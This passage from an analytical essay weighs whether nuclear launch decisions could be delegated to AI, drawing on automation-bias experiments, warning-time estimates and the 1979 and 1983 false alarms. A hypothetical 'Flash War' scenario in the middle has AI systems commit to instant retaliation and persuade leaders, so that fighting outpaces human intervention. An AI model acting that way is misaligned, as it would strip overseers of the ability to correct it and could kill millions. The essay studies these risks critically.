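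A government could also abandon its rule openly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China to build more capable AI would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time in a crisis, so they might delegate launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear-armed state would keep humans in control, and they think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Horowitz reaches a similar conclusion about states that fear a surprise attack.

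### What the experiments found

The prediction depends heavily on automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for this bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each was friendly or enemy.

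After five practice pictures, each cadet did ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

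They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. This group had done the same task in 2022, as part of a nine-country experiment with 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

The main comparison used the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds (20 of 516), against 9.0 percent for the public (143 of 1,592). These totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, so they understate how often bad advice led people to a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues also estimated the rates for only the rounds with bad AI advice, adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, and found 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

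The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public's answers.

Kahn and colleagues also measured the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice from a machine. It occurred in 44.4 percent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These figures are hard to interpret. Judging by the number of rounds, they seem to include cases where the AI agreed with an answer that was already right, and keeping that answer doesn't show aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

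Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' lower automation bias, but they didn't test that explanation. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice pictures right against 52 percent for the public. All the cadets also took part in 2025 and all the public in 2022, and by 2025 chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar to many people. The researchers argue that the three-year gap matters little because the task didn't change. But because the two groups took part in different years, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the academy from that of the date.

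People who know a little about AI may be more likely to trust it too much than people who know nothing about it. In the nine-country experiment, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with limited knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A minister who uses a chatbot every day but has never studied how it fails might be in the group most prone to this bias.

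An undergraduate researcher simulated a nuclear decision more closely by placing 113 participants in a situation like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of American missiles to be false. Participants read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden silence in North Korean communications. They had 1 minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

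In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless. Participants with AI support also saw an assessment, supposedly from a specially trained language model, that put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a strike. The researcher had written the assessments to see what people would do when the AI and the evidence disagreed. The numbers of people in the table were calculated from the percentages and the total of 113.

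| Participants' earlier experience | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI support | 8.8 percent (about 3 of 34) |
| AI that had been reliable in all four crises | 31.4 percent (about 11 of 35) |
| AI that had failed badly in one of the four | 9.1 percent (about 4 of 44) |

Participants with the reliable AI were more than three times as likely to launch as those with no AI, but this difference disappeared among participants who had seen the AI fail once before. This suggests that instructors could train people cheaply by deliberately making the AI fail during exercises.

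It also suggests how better AI could weaken human checking. Operators of a better system see fewer failures, so they have fewer reminders to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A more accurate system could let fewer errors through even if its operators catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 100 judgments and its operators catch 8, so 2 get through. An improved system makes only 1 error in 100, but its operators now trust it and catch only one error in five, so an average of 0.8 errors per 100 judgments get through. For sorting aircraft pictures, the improved system is clearly better. In nuclear warning, however, the operators are there to catch errors because missing even one could start a war.

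### What the experiments can't show about commanders

Neither experiment involved real commanders or real danger. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, and earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course grade. They spent seconds sorting pictures, a task much closer to a junior operator's work than a president's. Kahn and colleagues tested whether people acted on wrong advice, but not whether they failed to act because the machine raised no alarm. In early warning, that failure could mean missing an attack.

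Participants in the Korean experiment had an average age of 27, and 68 percent reported no significant relevant expertise. The central finding is based on about 11 launches in one group and 3 in another, all in a single crisis. No group received the same advice from a human, so participants might have trusted any adviser with a good record. They also had more power than Petrov, who could only report his judgment to his superiors.

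Real commanders might be less easily swayed, because they know the consequences of a mistake and are probably more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they might also be more easily swayed, because they would be under far greater stress, and because the software might draw on thousands of indicators instead of 25 and might have been reliable for years instead of four short exercises.

The experiments make it plausible that human approval can become a formality, but they don't show how often this would happen in a command post. They also suggest that it isn't inevitable, since the cadets did better than the public and one visible failure restored people's caution. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training against automation bias. But an armed force can undo good training with bad procedures. Kahn and colleagues warn that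 if senior officers write standing orders telling staff to trust the software more than its accuracy justifies, those officers are at fault, and the problem can't be blamed on the operators' bias.

### The argument that a machine might decide better

The argument for delegating more begins with the quality of AI's judgement. Gerras and Hill opened their series on military AI by arguing that it would soon make better decisions than even the most experienced commanders. If they are right, keeping people in charge would sometimes lead commanders to overrule better decisions made by AI.

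Hill and Gerras do not welcome this spread of delegation, and they write that they take no pleasure in arguing against the American policy of pairing people with AI. In the last part of their series (2024), they call for strong arms control measures and changes to how the United States buys and adopts technology.

They suggest that an AI designed to take account of danger to people may make more compassionate choices than a person using an AI designed only to support decisions. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people rated job applicants as more robotic, and less capable of complex thoughts and emotions, when told that an algorithm rather than a human analyst had selected the applicants. By analogy, an officer might care less about the people on a list if a machine had drawn it up.

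This is far from evidence about war. The comparison is also uneven, because the machine in Hill and Gerras's example has a goal that the officer's software lacks. Engineers could give the officer software that shows the expected civilian deaths for each option. A fair test would compare the machine with an officer using that software, but Hill and Gerras cite no study that does this.

In a nuclear war, it isn't clear what a compassionate machine should do. Suppose the North has destroyed the South's capital and a machine has to decide whether to retaliate. If it is designed to weigh every life equally, it will probably not retaliate, because doing so would kill millions and bring nobody back. Many people would call that the right choice, but if the North knew this beforehand, it would have less reason to fear attacking. Engineers could make the machine count only Southern lives, or give weight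 to punishment, but they would then be answering the moral question that the South's president was supposed to answer.

Cases where people overruled a machine that was right are better evidence for the recommendation. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. The Patriot crews in Iraq made the opposite mistake in 2003 when they trusted software that was wrong. An armed force could count both kinds of error in air defence and adjust its procedures, but it has no comparable record of nuclear decisions.

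Rendall and colleagues grant that delegation to AI could lead to more rational decisions, but they list several reasons for doubt. AI is improving unevenly, so a system that outperforms people at most tasks may still miss something a person would grasp at once. It may absorb the biases of its designers and training data, and adversaries may manipulate it. Kenneth Payne, a strategist they cite, thinks an AI that assumed its opponent was a rational actor might have made mistakes during the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

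These doubts could fade as AI improves, though the objection from accountability would remain.

### Would an AI trusted with the arsenal foresee disaster?

If AI becomes that capable, it might also become better at warning its owners about the risks of using it. Two commenters on Critch's essay disagreed about whether this would prevent a war like the one he describes.

One commenter doubted that Critch's scenarios would happen if engineers could build AI that really tried to help the people it worked for. The commenter thought that the United States and China, advised by such AI, might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but probably wouldn't.

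The other commenter answered with a version of the Flash War in which nobody means any harm. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI because they wrongly believe it is very good at them. The systems commit themselves to instant retaliation under certain conditions, tell the leaders, and persuade them in good faith that this is the best strategy. When those conditions arise, the fighting moves too fast for the leaders to step in.

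The doubter found it hard to believe that governments would ever need or choose to delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. An AI powerful enough that leaders would let it launch nuclear weapons without their direction should also be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. Two sides might still destroy each other after failing to reach a bargain, but on average this shouldn't surprise them, because the AI should have warned them with calibrated forecasts. In calibrated forecasts, events rated at 10 percent happen about one time in ten.

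The defender of the story replied that leaders might misjudge the AI's abilities. They might see it outperform people in many other fields and assume it would do the same in war. Competition could push them to deploy it before anyone had properly checked its abilities, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge the AI correctly, that might be only because researchers had first built realistic simulations and tools for examining how it reasoned about other AI systems.

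The doubter's argument holds only if leaders wait to delegate until the AI is good at this particular task. The Korean experiment gives some reason to think people are less careful than that, since four good results were enough to make many participants trust the AI over the evidence in front of them. Heads of government have advisers and far more time to examine a system in peacetime, but they would see its record mainly in exercises and smaller crises, which may be a poor guide to how it would perform in a nuclear one.

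Good forecasts might not prevent a disaster either, since a leader can hear an accurate warning and accept the risk. Suppose the AI correctly puts the chance of nuclear war at 2 percent in each of twenty crises, and the leader goes ahead every time. The chance of at least one war is then

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. The doubter allowed for leaders who knowingly gamble, and expected them to be rare. In this example, though, no single gamble looks reckless.

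The commenters also disagreed about whether leaders could take back control. The story's defender accepted that delegation might be reversible in principle, but thought leaders might not dare to reverse it once a war had begun. Suppose the South's president has let software direct the fighting around the island. Twenty minutes into a Northern attack, the president wants to switch it off. The staff no longer know where half their drones are or why the ships have moved, and the North's software is still running. The president can give the order, but the South might lose the island while its officers catch up. Leaving the software on may therefore look safer, even to a president who has begun to distrust it.

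For nuclear weapons, much depends on which decisions the president has delegated. Under present American arrangements, software that directed a conventional battle still couldn't order a nuclear launch. A leader could therefore lose practical control of the fighting and still withhold nuclear weapons. The Flash War described in the comments could happen only if the leaders had already given up the launch decision too.

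## Whether warning time and survivable forces make the two exceptions necessary

Whether a state needs either of the two proposed exceptions depends on how long missiles take to arrive and on which weapons and people survive the attack. Most publicly available figures are for an attack on the United States, but the same method of calculating warning time would work for any country.

### The minutes in a missile attack

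In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, sets out a timeline for an attack by Russian intercontinental missiles. In his timeline, satellites detect the rocket plumes after about one minute. By minute 4, warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America is under attack. If confidence is medium or high, officers reach the president between minutes 4 and 9, and the head of STRATCOM takes about a minute to explain the threat and the options. The president can then deliberate from minute 10 to minute 17. Ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15.

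The president must decide by minute 17 for the silo missiles to leave before the first Russian warheads land at about minute 27. After the decision, officers and launch crews need about five minutes to send the order, check it and prepare the missiles, which then take another five minutes to leave.

Blair's timeline therefore gives the president seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of less than ten. A timeline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative leaves two or three minutes at best, apparently because it allows more time to confirm that the attack is real.

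A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in only about 15 minutes, on the Congressional Research Service's estimate. If the other steps took as long as in Blair's timeline, the president would have to decide by minute 5 for all the silo missiles to escape, but the briefing would end at minute 10. Officers could hurry by calling at minute 4 and briefing the president in one minute. The president could then order a full launch immediately, or think for up to five minutes and save only the first missiles to leave. (The silos are far inland, so a missile aimed at them might take somewhat longer.)

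Automation would make the most difference in this case. A machine that ordered the launch at minute 4 could have every silo missile in the air by minute 14, but it would act on the first few minutes of data, before anyone had much chance to find a fault.

Some attacks might give no warning at all. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. A faster computer wouldn't help in that case, because it would have no sensor data about the attack.

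### The dispute over hypersonic gliders

A hypersonic glider rides a rocket to the edge of space, then glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course. Singer accepts that gliders are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but he thinks that because they can steer around sensors, they cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to under 10.

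Computer modelling gives less cause for alarm. In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) simulated a glider and a ballistic missile that used the same rocket. The glider took a shorter path than a ballistic missile on its usual high arc, so it arrived slightly sooner. But a ballistic missile on a flatter path, called a depressed trajectory, arrived before the glider because the air slowed it for less time.

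In one model, a glider begins its glide 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometres from the launch site, travelling at 6.1 kilometres per second. If it averaged about 5 kilometres per second over the remaining 5,000 kilometres, it would reach its target roughly 27 minutes after launch.

Satellites can also detect the large rocket that launches the glider, and then the glider itself, because friction with the air heats it to well over 1,000 degrees Celsius. Tracy and Wright calculated that the older American warning satellites could follow a typical glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and newer ones for almost all of it. Radar is much less useful because the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying glider until it is within a few hundred kilometres.

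Much of the disagreement is therefore about when to start counting the warning time. The president has about as long as in an ordinary missile attack if the count starts at the first satellite detection, while Singer's figure of single-digit minutes is right if it starts at radar confirmation. But radar loses most of its value for checking a warning when the weapon is a glider, so the president would have less reason to trust the warning. A glider can also change direction, so the president may not know what it will hit.

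The table compares the three attacks. The figures marked "assumed" apply Blair's intervals to the other two.

| | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile fired from close by | Hypersonic glider over 8,100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27–30 minutes (Blair) | About 15 minutes (Congressional Research Service) | About 27 minutes (estimated from Tracy and Wright) |
| Satellites detect the launch | Minute 1 | Minute 1 (assumed) | Minute 1 (assumed) |
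| First assessment | Minute 4 | Minute 4 (assumed) | Minute 4 (assumed) |
| Briefing ends | Minute 10 | Minute 10 (assumed) | Minute 10 (assumed) |
| Radar confirms | Minutes 10–15 | No figure available | Last few minutes of flight |
| Last moment to order a full silo launch | Minute 17 | Minute 5 | Minute 17 |
| Time left for the leader | 7 minutes | None | 7 minutes, without radar confirmation |

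The result for gliders depends on the design. Tracy and Wright used data from the HTV-2, an experimental American glider that last flew in 2011. Breaking Defense questioned whether the HTV-2 was a good model for newer weapons, and noted that Tracy and Wright accept that better designs would change their results significantly. Any missile, gliding or not, also arrives sooner if an enemy fires it from closer.

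### Which decisions really take seconds

Some defensive decisions have to be made in seconds. The gun on the Southern frigate has about seven seconds to stop a cruise missile. An article from DIACC, a conference of air force chiefs in Dubai, describes a similar problem with hypersonic weapons. Air defences usually treat air and space threats separately, and defenders can lose time deciding which sensors and interceptors to use against a weapon that crosses between the two. Cyber defence can be just as urgent, because malicious code can spread through a network before an engineer has read the first alert.

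These decisions are also much safer to delegate because they don't commit the state to attacking anyone. If software disconnects a healthy computer, an engineer can reconnect it. If it fires an interceptor at a false target in an empty sky, the state loses only the interceptor.

Retaliation is different because much of it can wait, and the pressure to launch quickly applies to the missiles in silos. Even in Blair's timeline, which assumes the president launches on warning, American submarines begin firing only at minutes 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed. Bombers based in the United States begin releasing their weapons 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch.

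The Congressional Research Service considers damage to the command system an even more important reason for haste than damage to the weapons. A surviving submarine is little use for retaliation if nobody can send it an order. But this is a reason to build command posts and radio links that can survive an attack, and letting a machine launch early would not make them less vulnerable.

### Why launch on warning is a choice

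American commanders wanted launch on warning because Soviet submarine missiles could hit American silos before the missiles inside had left. A 1968 history from the US bomber and missile command, quoted by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, called firing on warning "the best military answer" to this threat. The Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote launch on warning and launch under attack into the nuclear war plan, despite criticism from inside the government.

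A government that adopted such a policy can also change it. In 2022 the Biden administration confirmed that American forces could withstand an initial attack and that a president need not rely on launching before it arrived. Another proposal, "decide under attack", would let a president order retaliation while missiles were in the air, for the military to carry out hours later. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, thinks the military is unlikely to accept this proposal because it could weaken deterrence and make allies less confident in American protection. It would also need a reliable way to cancel the order if the warning proved false, or it would only postpone a mistaken war.

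Some states have less freedom to wait. Suppose the South keeps all forty of its nuclear missiles in silos. If the North can destroy every silo in one attack, a Southern president who waits for the explosions loses the ability to retaliate. The South could have put some missiles on submarines, but it can't change its forces in seven minutes, so when the warning comes, launching may seem the only option.

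Defenders of prompt launch also argue that it discourages an attack, since an enemy gains little by destroying silos that may already be empty. According to the Congressional Research Service, some add that the risk of a mistaken launch is smaller than critics suppose, because a president would be unlikely to take an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. That second argument supports keeping a person in charge, because it relies on the president to doubt an ambiguous warning. An automatic system would need its own safeguard against acting on one.

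### Whether AI would buy the president time

If the main problem is a shortage of minutes, AI might help by processing warning data faster and leaving the decision to the president. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call this hope an illusion, for three reasons:

- A good record in tests is only an average, so officers would still have to check whether this particular warning was one of the rare mistakes.
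- AI can make strange errors that a person looking at the same data would not make.
- Much of the software is opaque, so finding out why it raised an alarm takes time.

They conclude that checking could use up the time AI saved, or more.

In Blair's timeline, satellites detect the launch at minute 1, and the first assessment is due at minute 4. If AI cut those three minutes to ten seconds, the president would have almost ten minutes to think instead of seven. If officers then spent four extra minutes finding out how the software had reached its conclusion, the president would have just under six minutes.

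But officers already check warnings, so only the extra checks that AI requires would reduce the time it saves. Officers could also do some of those checks while others get the president on the phone. Amoroso and colleagues show that the checks might use up the time saved, but they don't measure how long the checks would take.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could make checking warnings quicker. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect unusual sensor behaviour. Officers would then have fewer false tracks to investigate.

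The case for AI is most convincing for these narrower tasks. An engineer can test whether software recognizes a broken sensor, and an officer can check the result against other sensors. Software that reports an attack with 94 percent confidence and no explanation is much harder to check. But if even the narrower software classifies a real missile as a false track, the president loses time. Agahi also warns that AI may miss the political context that an officer would use to judge whether a launch is a threat.

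Software can't speed up every step of missile warning. A ground radar, for example, can't detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. The best use of any minutes that AI saves on other steps might be to wait for the radar.

### Other ways to make sure of retaliation

A government can deal with both exceptions without letting a machine launch anything, though most arrangements solve only one of the two problems.

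| Arrangement | If the leader has too little time | If no leader is left | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | The leader can wait | Someone must still give the order | Communication in wartime |
| Mobile launchers | The leader can wait if the launchers stay hidden | Someone must still give the order | An enemy may find them |
| Succession | Little help | Another official takes over | Confusion about who is in charge |
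| Pre-delegation | An officer can decide sooner | An officer can decide | The officer may start a war by mistake |
| Letters of last resort | No help for missiles in silos | A submarine captain follows the letter | The instructions may be out of date |
| Automatic launch | The machine launches within minutes | The machine launches | It may start a war by mistake |

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and relies on them, together with letters of last resort, to cover both cases. A prime minister doesn't need to fire before an attack lands, and a captain who has lost all contact can take time to establish what has happened. The captain might still draw the wrong conclusion from a long radio silence, but has hours or days to discover the mistake.

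The United States has moved the other way. Knight-Boyle notes that American submarine crews could physically launch their missiles without outside permission until 1997, when the Pentagon finished installing coded locks. The locks made an unauthorized launch harder, but they made surviving submarines more dependent on someone elsewhere to send the codes. If the United States adopted letters of last resort, as O'Brien suggests, it would presumably have to give captains access to the codes.

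It relies instead on keeping someone in command. One of its airborne command posts is always ready to take off within minutes, and the military moves these aircraft among bases so that an enemy can't be sure where to aim. Another type of aircraft can pass a president's order to submarines, bombers and missile crews.

Pre-delegation can give officers only limited authority. The last American arrangement, which ended in 1992, allowed the head of NORAD to use only low-yield nuclear weapons, only to defend American or Canadian territory, and only after trying repeatedly to reach the civilian leadership.

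Succession is the simplest arrangement, but it can be slow. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if someone assassinated the president, the United States might be less able to use its nuclear weapons until it was clear who had taken over, though surviving submarines could wait.

### Whether AI could find the hidden forces

Most of these alternatives depend on some weapons staying hidden. In a November 2025 podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, discussed whether AI could make those weapons easier to find. Winter-Levy described how AI might combine faint signals from thousands of underwater sensors, satellites and drones. It might also help an attacker hack into the systems a navy uses to communicate with its submarines.

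He still thought the physical obstacles were severe. The oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

An attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the South has ten submarines at sea and the North's AI has a 95 percent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding all ten is

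0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so there is a 40 percent chance that at least one escapes. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The North also couldn't rehearse the attack against the real submarines, so it would have little basis for trusting the 95 percent.

Mobile launchers look more exposed. States parade them in public, which gives an adversary images to train software on, and AI could search far more satellite pictures than human analysts can. Lalwani pointed to cheap defences such as decoys, netting over roads and moving at night or under cloud. Those hiding launchers and those searching for them can both keep improving their methods, and neither can be sure who is ahead.

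The greatest danger may come from a sudden advance in AI. If an adversary began using AI to analyse data it already had, the other side might not notice that its launchers had become easier to find. Winter-Levy warned of periods when a state's forces are vulnerable because AI has improved faster than the state could adapt.

Goldstein and Salib consider what governments might do if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, threatened their arsenals. A government might give launch authority to more people, or build a dead-hand system that fired unless someone regularly sent a coded signal to stop it. Goldstein and Salib consider such measures extraordinarily dangerous, but think a sufficiently frightened government might adopt them.

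AI detection would therefore strengthen the case for the first exception, because a state that could no longer hide its weapons would have less time to use them. But automation would help only if the state also had warning, since even the best automatic system would have nothing left to launch if the North sank the South's submarines before anyone noticed.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think cyber attacks may be the most plausible way for AI to prevent retaliation, because a digital network is easier to reach than a bunker 700 metres underground. This threat may not justify the second exception, because an automatic launcher would need sensors and communication links of its own, and a hacker who got into them might be able to block a launch or cause one. A submarine captain with written orders in a safe doesn't depend on such a network.

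### How rare accidental launches would have to be

A simple calculation shows what an automatic system would have to achieve. All the figures are invented. Suppose the South faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear attack each year, and automatic retaliation would discourage one attack in ten. The system then reduces the yearly risk by

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

which means it prevents an average of one war in 10,000 years. If an accidental launch would be as bad as the war it prevents, the system makes the South safer only if it causes such a launch less than once in 10,000 years.

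Survivable forces make that standard harder to meet. If the South already has submarines and letters of last resort, the North has little reason to think a surprise attack could succeed. Automation might then deter only one attack in a hundred, so accidental launches would have to happen less than once in 100,000 years.

The South could keep the system off except in a crisis. If the chance of attack during one crisis were 1 in 100 and automation still discouraged a tenth of attacks, accidental launches would equal the attacks prevented at a rate of one per 1,000 crises. That limit may be harder to meet than it looks, because a crisis is also when a false warning is most believable and an enemy is most likely to interfere with the sensors.

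Nobody could establish such a low accident rate by observation. The calculation used for the gun crews' practice targets shows that the South would need about 30,000 years without an accident to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000 years.

The calculation also compares automation with doing nothing. If one more submarine deterred as many attacks, the South would gain as much without adding a machine that could launch by mistake. Defenders of automatic launch would have to show that it reduces the risk of war more than the alternatives do, even after counting the accidents it might cause.

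## Whether a machine can judge an attack: false alarms and simulated crises

A system that is allowed to launch by accident at most once in 10,000 years would have to tell real attacks from false warnings almost perfectly. There has been no nuclear missile attack to test it on, but warning computers have reported attacks that weren't happening, and officers have had to judge those reports within minutes. Two of these false alarms, one American and one Soviet, come up in many arguments about machines and nuclear weapons.

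### NORAD's alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The computer system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The missiles were part of a test scenario that had somehow appeared on the live display, as defense secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter in a memo declassified as part of *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

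Officers found the mistake by checking the sensors behind the display. Within about a minute, staff at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile force noticed inconsistencies. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. The officers held a threat assessment conference, one level below the one that would have included the president. Brown wrote that they rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm.

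Some forces had still reacted. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though Carter was not on it. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews on the Great Plains receiving the warning and strapping themselves into their chairs. Both accounts could be true if the crews received the warning but no order to raise their alert.

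Other details are harder to reconcile. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD concluded eight minutes after they appeared that an "attack was underway". In Brown's account, the officers had already rejected the warning by then. His version warrants some caution because he was defending a system his own department ran. The cause is also uncertain. Early press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong training tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

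Robert Gates, a White House official at the time who later ran the CIA, recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. In a third call, one minute before he planned to ring the president, he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979. The Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980, but blames the stray test software that caused the November alarm. In either version, Carter, the only person who could have ordered a launch, hadn't heard about the warning when the third call came.

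The November alarm was one of at least six warnings or alerts between October 1979 and June 1980, and they had very different causes. In October, a West Coast radar reported a submarine missile "with high confidence" (Odom, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, 1979). Two days later, the cause was still unknown, although the software should have been able to tell falling space debris from a missile (Odom, *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, 1979). In March 1980, the sensors correctly detected Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands. Officers held a conference because the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, 1980).

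In June 1980, a faulty chip in a NORAD computer replaced some zeros in routine messages with twos. The displays showed two missiles, then none, then 200, and different command posts sometimes saw different numbers, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Bomber crews started their engines before commanders called off the alert.

### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Forden and colleagues explain that the satellites had detected sunlight, which one cloud after another had started to reflect.

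Petrov had several reasons for doubt, according to a case study by Chatham House, a British think tank. No radar had confirmed the launches. He expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles and to come from more than one base. Even the reliability rating made him suspicious, because the system shouldn't have been able to give its highest rating in those conditions. He also knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the satellites into service and that many had failed, and he had spent several weeks fixing faults in the main computer.

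Other evidence supported the warning. Readings from more satellites in the same network matched the original report, and bad weather prevented Petrov from checking the launches visually. Relations with the United States were also very tense. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders had feared an American surprise attack for years. Petrov reported a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds were "50/50".

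Analysts disagree about how close the false alarm came to causing a launch. Petrov's account suggests that officers of the Soviet General Staff were calling him for information, so Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, more senior commanders would still have had to assess the warning before any decision to launch.

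Chatham House writes that the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation. But it also says the Soviet posture at the time was probably launch under attack, which meant waiting for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. Under that posture, if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, his superiors might have issued a preliminary command to prepare the command system to carry a launch order. The missiles would probably have stayed in their silos, because no explosions would have followed. Petrov made the right decision under great pressure, but the evidence doesn't support the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

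### Whether software could have rejected these alarms

A computer could probably have caught the false alarm of November 1979. The display showed missiles that the sensors had not detected, and software can compare the two faster than an officer can. But it would have needed data directly from the sensors. An automatic launcher connected only to NORAD's display system would have received a report of a massive attack and no evidence against it.

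The Soviet alarm would have been harder for software to reject. As Chatham House accepts, engineers could have added a rule that an attack by five missiles is unlikely, but they would have had to think of it beforehand. They would also have had to decide how much the software should discount its own satellite data. Depp and Scharre (2024) use the Petrov case in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* to argue that AI often lacks the understanding of context that people bring to a warning.

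Petrov's case is only partly reassuring about human judgement, however. If he really thought the odds were even, another competent officer might have confirmed the attack. Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, believed that Petrov hadn't been trained to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment as final. Officers with that training might respond much as a machine would. People had also decided to shoot down the Korean airliner, which they mistook for an American spy plane.

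Luck may also have contributed to the success of human checking. In the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that if the American alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis, commanders might have launched bombers or done something more dangerous.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. This is called the base-rate problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that the South suffers a nuclear attack once in 100 years on average, and its system detects 99 percent of attacks. A false alarm passes every check once in 20 years. Over 10,000 years, the system would correctly report 99 attacks and wrongly report 500. The chance that a particular alarm is real is therefore

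99 / (99 + 500) ≈ 0.17,

or about 17 percent. A machine that launched whenever an alarm passed every check would be wrong about five times out of six. It would also start a nuclear war by mistake once every 20 years.

None of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 passed every check, so a rate of one in 20 years may be much too pessimistic. But the true rate is unknown, and the result depends heavily on it.

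The result also depends on the political situation. Suppose the South is in a tense month with a 1 in 100 chance of attack, while false alarms remain as rare as before. The chance that an alarm is real rises to about 70 percent, with the same sensors. Software could easily do this calculation, but someone would have to enter an estimate of how likely an attack was that month.

The same calculation can include Petrov's point about the number of missiles. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with five or fewer missiles, but half of all false alarms would show that few. Over 10,000 ordinary years, the South could then expect about one real alarm of this size and 250 false ones. The chance that the alarm is real falls from 17 percent to about 0.4 percent. Even in the tense month, it would be less than 5 percent.

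### Waiting for explosions and lost contact

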